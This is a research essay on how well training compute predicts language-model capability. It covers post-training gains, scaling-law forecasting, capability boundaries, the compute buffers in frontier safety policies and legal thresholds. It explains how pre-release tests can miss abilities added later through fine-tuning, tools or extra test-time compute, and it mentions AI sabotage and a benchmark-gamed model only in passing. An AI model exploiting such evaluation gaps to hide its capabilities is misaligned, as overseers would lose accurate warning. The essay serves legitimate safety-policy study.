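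The researchers applied the same instruction tuning, then the same reinforcement learning, to versions saved at different points in pretraining. Instruction tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points to each version. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the version that had completed 10% of pretraining and 20.3 points to the fully pretrained one.

Some of this growth could come from measuring gains in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 5.6% is nearly as large in log-odds as a rise from 15% to 35%, so a weak model can improve a lot without gaining many points. The steady gains from instruction tuning are some evidence against this explanation, because those gains should also have looked smaller in the early versions. Still, this is one recipe on one 7-billion-parameter model, and the 5.7-fold growth in points doesn't translate directly into a growing multiple of compute.

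Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, and that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. Epoch AI suggests in its February essay that reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

### A wider spread or a steeper line

Whether post-training widens the spread depends on who uses the methods. Suppose it improves a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as much as using 5 times the training compute would, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP as much as using 10 times would. The first then performs like an average base model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the second like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The tenfold difference in training compute becomes a twentyfold difference in effective compute, so scores rise more steeply with training compute.

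If post-training helps every developer in the same way, two models with equal compute and equally good base models still get equal scores. If one base model is better, post-training widens the gap in points between them. But it also raises the slope used to convert points into compute by the same proportion, so their compute factors relative to other post-trained models stay the same. Post-training then multiplies the effect of pretraining compute without widening the spread in compute factors.

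The spread widens when developers differ in their post-training. In the example, a developer without the new methods falls further behind as compute grows, by a factor of 5 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 10 at 10²⁵. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis, so their 41-fold gap doesn't include this difference. Adding an independent tenfold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles would raise it to about 79-fold, if both sources of variation follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

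Developers adopted the methods at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, on three of four measures. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, the commenter nostalgebraist breaks a similar trend down by company and argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The later acceleration could reflect help from coding agents, which nostalgebraist regards as the prevailing explanation, rather than large-scale reasoning training. If it did come from that training, these two leading developers differed in their use of it for about a year.

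That difference has probably shrunk, since most leading models are now trained to reason, but a new method could create a similar one. For now, post-training seems both to steepen the line relating capability to compute and to spread models more widely around it. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 suggests that a difference in post-training can outweigh a large difference in pretraining.

### Improvements after release

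A model's post-training can change after the model is tested, unlike its architecture and pretraining data. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million and note that some improvements cost less than 0.01% of the original training, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000. Anyone with a copy of an open model can tune it further, and users of a closed model can add tools, better prompts or software that runs many copies as a team. None of this changes the model's recorded training compute. A test before release therefore measures the model with the methods the testers used, and later methods could raise its ability above any boundary fitted to earlier post-trained models.

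The improvement can be narrow. In Chang and colleagues' main experiments, reinforcement learning raised three finished models' scores on practical procedures by 10 to 13 points, while their average on 12 other tests rose by about a point or less. Such a change would barely show up on a general benchmark. The experiments also show that a task doesn't need an automatic answer key, because another model can grade the answers. The same kind of training may therefore work for dangerous skills that are hard to check by program.

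More test-time compute can have a similar effect without any further training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of models. The first kind benefits from extra thinking only up to the amount it used per task in training, while the second keeps improving well beyond that. A safety test with a modest budget per task can miss what a model of the second kind would do with a much larger budget. The expense is only a temporary barrier, since the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

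Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects the quality of data and architecture as well as compute. Kaplan objects that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had already acknowledged this limitation. A limit on pretraining could also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit wouldn't apply.

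## Can the spread be narrowed before a model is trained?

A developer that keeps its training recipe fixed can forecast how capable its next model will be much more accurately than it could from compute alone. In one large set of experiments, the forecasting errors were equivalent to about a 2-fold gap in compute, compared with the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found among released models. An outsider who knows only the compute can't tell where in the spread a new model will land, but can estimate how high the best models with that much compute usually score.

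### Extrapolating within one recipe

The most direct method is to train a series of small models with the same data, architecture and training method as the planned run, fit a curve to their results, and extend it to that run. Keeping these three factors the same removes most of the causes of the spread.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted results on the programming test HumanEval, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

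−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a × C^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is compute, and a and k are positive constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI sorted 149 of the 164 problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

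OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely to estimate a pass rate. A dangerous ability could be hard to predict for the same reason if every smaller model failed at it. Trends can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a worse score.

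The forecasts were also more useful because post-training had only a modest effect at the time. GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. If a model gains a lot from reasoning training, a forecast of the base model's performance is much less useful for predicting the finished model's.

### How often the extrapolation works

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained 130 models at Apple and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted a formula much like OpenAI's, with scores corrected for guessing, to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute had an average error of 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the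 mathematics test GSM8K.

At the MMLU-Pro slope, 2 points near the middle of a test's range correspond to about 1.3 times the compute. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90th and 10th percentiles differ by about a factor of 2 in compute. A more recent forecast, from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), was closer. It predicted an average score of 0.3837 on a collection of tests for a run of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the model scored 0.3865.

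Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as pretraining loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up could change the pattern. CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one study but not in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar. A trend appeared when the models covered a wider range of losses.

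The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, which removes some of the irregular cases. Their method works once models have begun to show a skill. The 39% figure is a better guide for a developer who picks a task without first checking that it scales smoothly.

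Forecasts are also less reliable when the target model uses far more compute than the models they are based on. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict how well the largest model in the Pythia family would solve mathematical word problems. Predictions from compute became reliable only when the fit included models whose compute was within about a factor of 100 of the target's. OpenAI had predicted HumanEval performance across a factor of 1,000, but only for problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

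A curve can also fit early results well and still give a poor forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used early versions of one 7-billion-parameter model to predict its score on HellaSwag after about 18 times as many training steps. A forecast based on loss fitted the early scores well but overshot the final score by about 9 points, while one based on a measure designed for the task was off by 0.3 points.

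Some scaling laws fail because the small models they are fitted to were poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. At each size, they tried different combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations per size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

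Small models need this much tuning because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one chip. But extending the curve magnifies small errors in the fit, and the study tested its laws only up to 268 million parameters.

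The main practical difficulty is keeping the recipe fixed. Developers often improve their data or post-training between the small runs and the large one, and the 41-fold gap is between models from the same developers. If the changes help, the finished model will perform better than forecast.

### Effective compute

Effective compute accounts for some changes in training recipe, because a more efficient run counts as a larger one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used this idea to estimate that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018.

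For language models, one way to calculate it is from pretraining loss. A developer fits a scaling law to a reference recipe and finds the compute at which that recipe would reach the new model's loss. Rearranging the general formula from the first section gives

effective compute = (A / (L − L∞))^(1/α)

L is the new model's loss, and A, α and the floor L∞ come from the reference recipe. Suppose the new model's loss above the floor is 10% lower than the reference recipe would give with the same compute. With the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula, its effective compute is about 1.8 times its actual compute.

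This accounts for improvements in architecture and optimisation. It also corrects for overtraining, which raises a model's loss at a given level of compute and so lowers its effective compute.

Changes in training data are harder to capture because the result depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code. In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues therefore use loss as a guide to capability only when the training data stays the same.

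Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from post-training. GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 would have nearly equal effective compute by this measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) counted improvements from fine-tuning in months because the company had no metric for their effect.

A developer could include post-training by calculating effective compute from test scores instead of loss. But test scores aren't available before the run, so the developer has to use smaller models to forecast either the scores or the loss. Effective compute therefore still depends on the first method.

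### Observational scaling laws

A third approach uses models that others have already trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto drew on about 100 public models. Their main analysis covers 77 base models in 21 families.

Each model had scores on eight standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one usually do well on the others, so the scores are largely repetitive. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the weighted averages of the scores that best preserve the differences between models. Three such averages accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The second mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third programming.

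The method then links compute to these capabilities, and the capabilities to a harder task:

capability = family slope × log₁₀(compute) + family constant

log-odds of success on the task = weighted sum of capabilities + constant

The first equation has different constants for each family, because some recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. The second equation is the same for all families, so two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the harder task, even if one took far more compute to train.

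For example, the published line for general ability in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family gives a value of 0.34 at 10²³ FLOP. The line for Meta's Llama 2 family reaches that value at about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so a Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ FLOP matches the general ability of a Llama 2 model trained with about 2.6 times the compute. The slopes also differ. Tenfold more compute adds 0.52 to general ability in the Llama 2 family but only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family.

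Ruan and colleagues tested the second equation by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. They chose four tasks on which earlier research had reported sudden jumps in ability. The table shows their published prediction errors, converted to points on a 100-point scale.

| Task | Typical error using training compute | Typical error using capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
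| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In another test, they used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would carry out tasks over many steps as agents. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, and the prediction for GPT-4 on a second agent benchmark was off by about 6 points. The method also predicted how much step-by-step prompting would help stronger models.

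These are good results for abilities that are hard to predict from compute. But the capability-based predictions in the table used the stronger models' own scores on standard benchmarks, so they couldn't have been made before those models were trained.

To forecast a dangerous ability before training, a developer would first use the family's line to predict the new model's capabilities, then use the second equation to predict the dangerous ability from those. The errors from both steps would add up. The first step also needs several smaller models from the same family, and most families have only three to five sizes. A new training recipe has no line until the developer trains some small versions.

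The method is probably most useful just after training, when a few cheap tests could indicate whether a model is likely to have an ability that is expensive or risky to test. Even then, it could miss an ability that the developer specifically trained for. Ruan and colleagues mainly studied simple prompting, and they list fine-tuning, heavier use of test-time compute and leaked test questions as topics for further work.

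### The best attainable score

In the fourth method, Zhang and colleagues estimated a capability boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given training compute, rather than predicting individual models' scores. They combined about 5,000 existing test results with more than 2,000 of their own, for models released between 2022 and 2026. Most of these models are post-trained versions of open models, and each is assigned the training compute of its base model.

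The curve for each test has an S shape:

boundary score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀(compute)))

The constant y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve with a penalty called pinball loss, which places it near the top of the data, whereas an ordinary fit would put it through the middle. The penalty is 0.98 times the distance from the curve for a model above it and only 0.02 times the distance for a model below it. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the total penalty as long as more than 2% of models are above it.

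The researchers did not use the highest score at each level of compute, because the highest score tends to rise as more people release models, even if methods stay the same. It can also depend on a single odd result. One version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on the reasoning test BBH, while the next best version scored 36%.

To test whether the boundary holds over time, they divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and compared each curve with models from the following period. On four of the six tests, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The next table gives the estimated boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP for all six tests.

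| Test | What it covers | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Result on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Too many above the curve at first |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Within 2 percentage points |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 56.3% | Within 2 percentage points |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Boundary kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Within 2 percentage points |
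| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Within 2 percentage points |

The 2-point error is in the share of models above the curve, and it doesn't measure how far above the curve they scored. If the intended share is 2%, an error of 2 points means that anywhere from none to 4% of the later models were above it. Across all six tests, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute improves the estimate, but the curve looks stable partly because few models score above any high line.

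The clearest failure is in mathematics. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the table's mathematics boundary for that much compute is only 53.9%. The two estimates come from different fits, but a gap this large suggests that the table's figure is far too low for recent models.

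### Why an upper edge suits a warning

A warning based on the average score fails when a model does much better than average, which is the case that matters most for safety. If scores are spread evenly around the average, half of all models exceed it. A warning based on the upper boundary of scores already allows for good data, efficient architecture and strong post-training, but only to the extent that existing models have them.

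The boundary, formed by the best post-trained scores, also rises with compute much more consistently than the scores of base models, where a model trained with more compute often scores lower than one trained with less. Base models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so testing a base model on those two would greatly understate what post-training could achieve.

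To set a warning level, someone could choose a worrying score and find the compute at which the boundary curve reaches it. With less compute than that, fewer than 2% of models should reach the score. But if developers release 35 independent models trained with the same amount of compute, there is about an even chance that at least one will exceed the boundary. If a single dangerous model is enough to cause serious harm, a stricter boundary would be safer, though it would rest on even fewer examples.

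A new training method could make the whole boundary curve too low. If a method were worth ten times the compute, about the gain Epoch AI estimated for the first reasoning models, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could reach the score that the old curve gives for 10²⁵. Zhang and colleagues point out that too many new models above the curve would reveal such a change, and someone could then refit it. By then, however, the first models made with the new method would already exist.

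The tests of the boundary also covered only compute levels that appeared in the earlier data. A warning often concerns a run larger than any before it, where the curve must be extrapolated. For leading closed models with known compute, the boundary rose clearly with compute on GPQA but didn't rise at all on MATH Level 5 or a mock mathematics competition.

The same problem could affect narrow dangerous skills. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the benchmark scores to a few components, as Ruan and colleagues had done, only the first component's boundary rose clearly with compute, while the boundaries of the next two were almost flat. Compute seems to set a useful limit on general ability, but it is a poor guide to which specialised skills a developer has chosen to train.

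### Who can use each method

The methods that predict an individual model most precisely need information that usually only its developer has.

| Method | What the forecaster needs before the run | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe | Results from small models trained in the same way | The developer |
| Effective compute | A forecast of the new model's loss and a reference curve for the same text | The developer |
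| Observational scaling laws | Scores and compute for smaller models in the same family | The developer, or an outsider if several sizes are public |
| Capability boundary | The planned compute and scores from existing models | Anyone who knows the planned compute |

An outside body could keep the boundary up to date with fairly little testing. By choosing which models to test, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR. It would be harder to find out how much compute was used to train closed models.

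Developers could also share their forecasts without revealing the recipes behind them. In its 2023 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become common practice. A regulator with a record of these predictions could check how often a developer's models had exceeded its forecasts, and by how much. The regulator could then judge how far to trust the next forecast while the model was still in training.

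## Is the spread smaller than the margin a warning needs?

A sixfold margin in compute is too small for released models in general, about right for leading models that resemble one another, and more than enough for a developer that keeps its recipe fixed. Sixfold was the largest multiple that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included in their first safety policies. If models differ as much as the 41-fold gap suggests, about one model in nine would become dangerous with a sixth of the compute that an average model needs.

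### The first buffers

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set the most detailed margin. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the security each one required. Anthropic would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

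The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. Suppose that level is 600 units, so the warning threshold is 100. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test is due at 396 units, four times as much. That test triggers the warning while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

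If a model triggered the warning before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to its parameters and consider deleting them. For more dangerous levels, the policy also suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a similar design with a longer interval. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted to be confident that its alarms would trip before a model came within a factor of six of a critical level. A model that fell just short of triggering an alarm could therefore reach the critical level exactly when the next test was due. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective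 compute corresponds to a model with 2 to 2.5 times as many parameters.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It planned to forecast risks rather than set a numerical buffer, because some safeguards, such as stronger security, take time to build. In one of its example scenarios, a new prompting technique leads the company to forecast a critical level of hacking ability within six months.

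All three policies compare a developer's new models with its own earlier ones in terms of effective compute, which should already include the benefit of better methods. A sixfold margin in effective compute is therefore safer than a sixfold margin in training compute, provided the developer measures effective compute well. Anthropic's definition covered improvements in fine-tuning, but its example measure was loss on a test set, which misses most of what post-training adds.

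### What the newer policies require

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three early policies have changed a great deal, and their main testing rules no longer depend on a fixed multiple of compute.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

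Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the idea of a buffer but does not specify its size. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety justification. It sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

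OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if OpenAI uses it only internally. It also covers smaller updates and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable. OpenAI can select a version for testing during training if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI says it revised the policy partly because advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before.

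In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again, to cover training as well as deployment more fully. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still writing the framework for this.

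These rules can account for gains that training compute doesn't reflect. But a test of a finished model gives no warning before training, and an outsider can't easily check whether a developer was right to call a model "significantly more capable". A fixed multiple is easier to verify, if the developer discloses how it measures effective compute.

### The legal thresholds

Legislators have kept compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its compute, and the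 Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

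These laws use compute thresholds to determine which models and companies get closer attention. None of them treats a model as dangerous just because it crosses the threshold, or requires its developer to stop training there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the California and EU rules, covers models defined by legal compute thresholds, while its separate Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds.

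### How often a model would cross the line early

Suppose an average model becomes dangerous at a known amount of training compute. A model trained with less can still become dangerous if its training recipe is good enough. With a sixfold margin, the warning comes at a sixth of that compute, so a model would need a compute factor of at least six to become dangerous before the warning.

If compute factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90th and 10th percentiles lie 2.56 standard deviations apart. A 41-fold gap is 1.61 orders of magnitude, so the standard deviation is 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63 orders of magnitude. The chance of crossing early is then

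chance = 1 − Φ(log₁₀(margin) / 0.63)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above the mean. A factor of six is 0.78 orders of magnitude, or 1.24 standard deviations, and about 11% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. To cut the chance of exceeding the margin to 1%, the margin must be 2.33 standard deviations, which is 1.46 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 29.

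The table repeats the calculation for two narrower spreads. The 8-fold spread is a rough upper estimate for the nine leading open models with similar compute. Their scores covered 7.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a bell curve, the range of nine values is usually a little wider than the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so that gap is probably a little under 7.5 points. Converting it to compute with the Llama slopes gives a factor of about 3 to 8. The threefold spread is a hypothetical figure for models built from one recipe.

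| Gap between 90th and 10th percentiles | Chance of crossing with a 2-fold margin | With a 4-fold margin | With a 6-fold margin | Margin needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41-fold, released models | 32% | 17% | 11% | 29-fold |
| 8-fold, leading open models | 20% | 4% | 1.4% | 6.6-fold |
| 3-fold, one recipe | 5% | 0.06% | 0.001% | 2.7-fold |

For the leading open models, the margin needed for a 1% chance is very close to the sixfold buffers of 2023 and 2024. This is probably a coincidence. The spread was estimated from only nine models, all of them successful, so it could easily be too low.

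These figures are all for a single model. If ten developers independently trained models with a sixth of the average dangerous compute, and the 41-fold spread applied, there would be a 68% chance that at least one model reached the dangerous level of capability. Keeping that chance at 1% would require a margin of about 88-fold.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that anyone knows how much compute an average model needs to become dangerous. Nobody has measured this for biological weapons or for sabotage by an AI system. If the estimate is ten times too high, a supposed 29-fold margin is really about threefold.

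It also assumes that a dangerous skill varies as much as scores on MMLU-Pro, the academic test behind the 41-fold figure, and that the spread and slope are the same for the largest models as for the sample. It further assumes that the models being compared come from the same period, that the test detects everything a model can do, and that nobody improves the model after the test.

Removing compute errors and luck in training could narrow the gap to about 21-fold. A sixfold margin would then leave a 7% chance of crossing, and reducing that chance to 1% would take a 16-fold margin. Differences in reasoning training could instead widen the gap to about 79-fold. A sixfold margin would then leave a 15% chance of crossing, and reducing it to 1% would take a 53-fold margin.

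The assumption of a bell curve matters most when the acceptable chance is very small. With a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the same 41-fold gap gives almost the same 11% chance for a sixfold margin, but the margin needed for a 1% chance rises from 29-fold to 91-fold. The published gap provides little information about the tails, so the estimate for a sixfold margin is much more reliable than the estimate of the margin needed to make the risk very small.

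### When one developer's test is used for another's model

Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it would need six times as much compute to reach a dangerous ability. That result may not show that a second developer's model, trained with the same compute as the first, is also safe, because models trained with the same compute can differ in capability.

But the first model may have been unusually weak for its compute, and the second may be unusually strong. The second crosses the line if its compute factor is at least six times the first one's. If the two factors vary independently, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 0.63, or 0.89 orders of magnitude. The second model then has about a 19% chance of crossing the line, nearly twice the chance for a model measured against a known average.

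The chance that the second model crosses the line depends heavily on how good the tested model was for its compute. It falls to about 1% if the tested model was one standard deviation better than average and rises to 41% if it was one standard deviation worse. If the tested model was at the 10th percentile, an average model with the same compute would already be slightly over the line.

The 19% chance is probably too low for two different companies, because the 41-fold gap leaves out average differences between developers. The chance would be 6% with the 8-fold spread for leading open models and 0.2% with a threefold spread.

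### Successive models from one recipe

The risk is much lower for a developer that keeps its recipe fixed. With a threefold spread, a model trained with a sixth of the average dangerous compute has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of crossing the danger threshold. A 2.7-fold margin would keep the chance at 1%. The forecasting errors in the previous section were equivalent to only about a twofold spread, though they came from ordinary benchmarks and models much smaller than today's largest.

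These low chances apply only while the whole margin remains. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a model that just missed the alarm could grow fourfold before the next test, shrinking the margin to a factor of 1.5. Suppose the developer measured that fourfold growth in training compute, and the old and new models varied independently around the average for their compute. The new model would cross the line about 25% of the time with a threefold spread, and 42% of the time with a 41-fold spread.

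Measuring the step between tests in effective compute avoids much of this problem, because an unusually good model reaches the next test sooner. A dangerous skill could still grow faster than the general measure. Testing more often also helps. If each step were at most a doubling, the sixfold buffer would leave a factor of three after the largest step. With a threefold spread, the chance of crossing the threshold would then fall from 25% to about 3%.

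Developers rarely keep a recipe fixed, so the threefold figure is best treated as what a careful forecast could achieve if the developer also tested each major change in small models first.

### The margins in months

Safeguards take time to build, so it helps to know how long a margin lasts. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of roughly 4.5 to 5 a year. At that rate, a 41-fold increase takes 2.3 to 2.5 years.

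But capability also improves through better methods. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, and in the Llama families a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 7 to 14 points. These figures imply that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 10 to 100 a year. The next table shows how long each multiple lasts at these two rates.

| Multiple | Growth in training compute alone | Overall progress at the frontier |
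|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 10 to 11 months | 4 to 7 months |
| 6-fold | 13 to 14 months | 5 to 9 months |
| 29-fold | 25 to 27 months | 9 to 18 months |
| 41-fold | 28 to 30 months | 10 to 19 months |

The second rate is the better one for a warning about capability. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts five to nine months instead of more than a year. Anthropic uses similar arithmetic in its 2026 policy to explain what a doubling in the rate of AI progress would mean. In its example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If that took a year, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. At the doubled rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the buffer would last about five months.

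The table also helps to reconcile the 41-fold gap with the gap of about half a year among the nine leading open models. The 41-fold gap looks more than four times as long as the half-year gap if we convert it to time at the rate of compute growth, but one and a half to three times as long if we use the overall rate of progress. The rest of the difference probably comes from the small and specialised models behind the 41-fold figure.

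The half-year figure is more relevant to a warning about the next leading model, but a gap of that size leaves little time. If two leading developers are half a year apart at equal compute, a rival's model could already have an ability that the tested model would not gain for another six months. That gap is longer than the three-month testing interval in the early policies.

### How much notice testing gave for Astra

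Warnings based on tests of an existing model can give little notice, as a recent case shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

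OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the preceding few days. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. The company tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

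The warning came before release but after the model existed, and some internal uses did not yet have the security that the new assessment required. The case is therefore evidence that safeguards need more notice than a late test provides. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give Astra's training compute or an earlier forecast of its hacking ability, so we can't tell whether compute would have provided that notice.

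OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence, and describes this practice as a safety margin. This kind of margin covers uncertainty in the tests, which a margin in compute does not.

### Single dangerous skills

Everything so far uses general scores, but safety policies are mostly about particular abilities. These may vary more, as scores on competition mathematics do.

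The 186-fold gap in mathematics corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.89 orders of magnitude. If a dangerous skill varied that much, a sixfold margin would fail 19% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a margin of about 115-fold, or one to two years of progress at the frontier's overall pace.

Mathematics may be a poor guide to other skills, because some developers probably trained for it specifically. Few developers would deliberately train a model to help make biological weapons. They are more likely to train for programming and hacking, because a program can check whether code works or an attack succeeds, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at programming.

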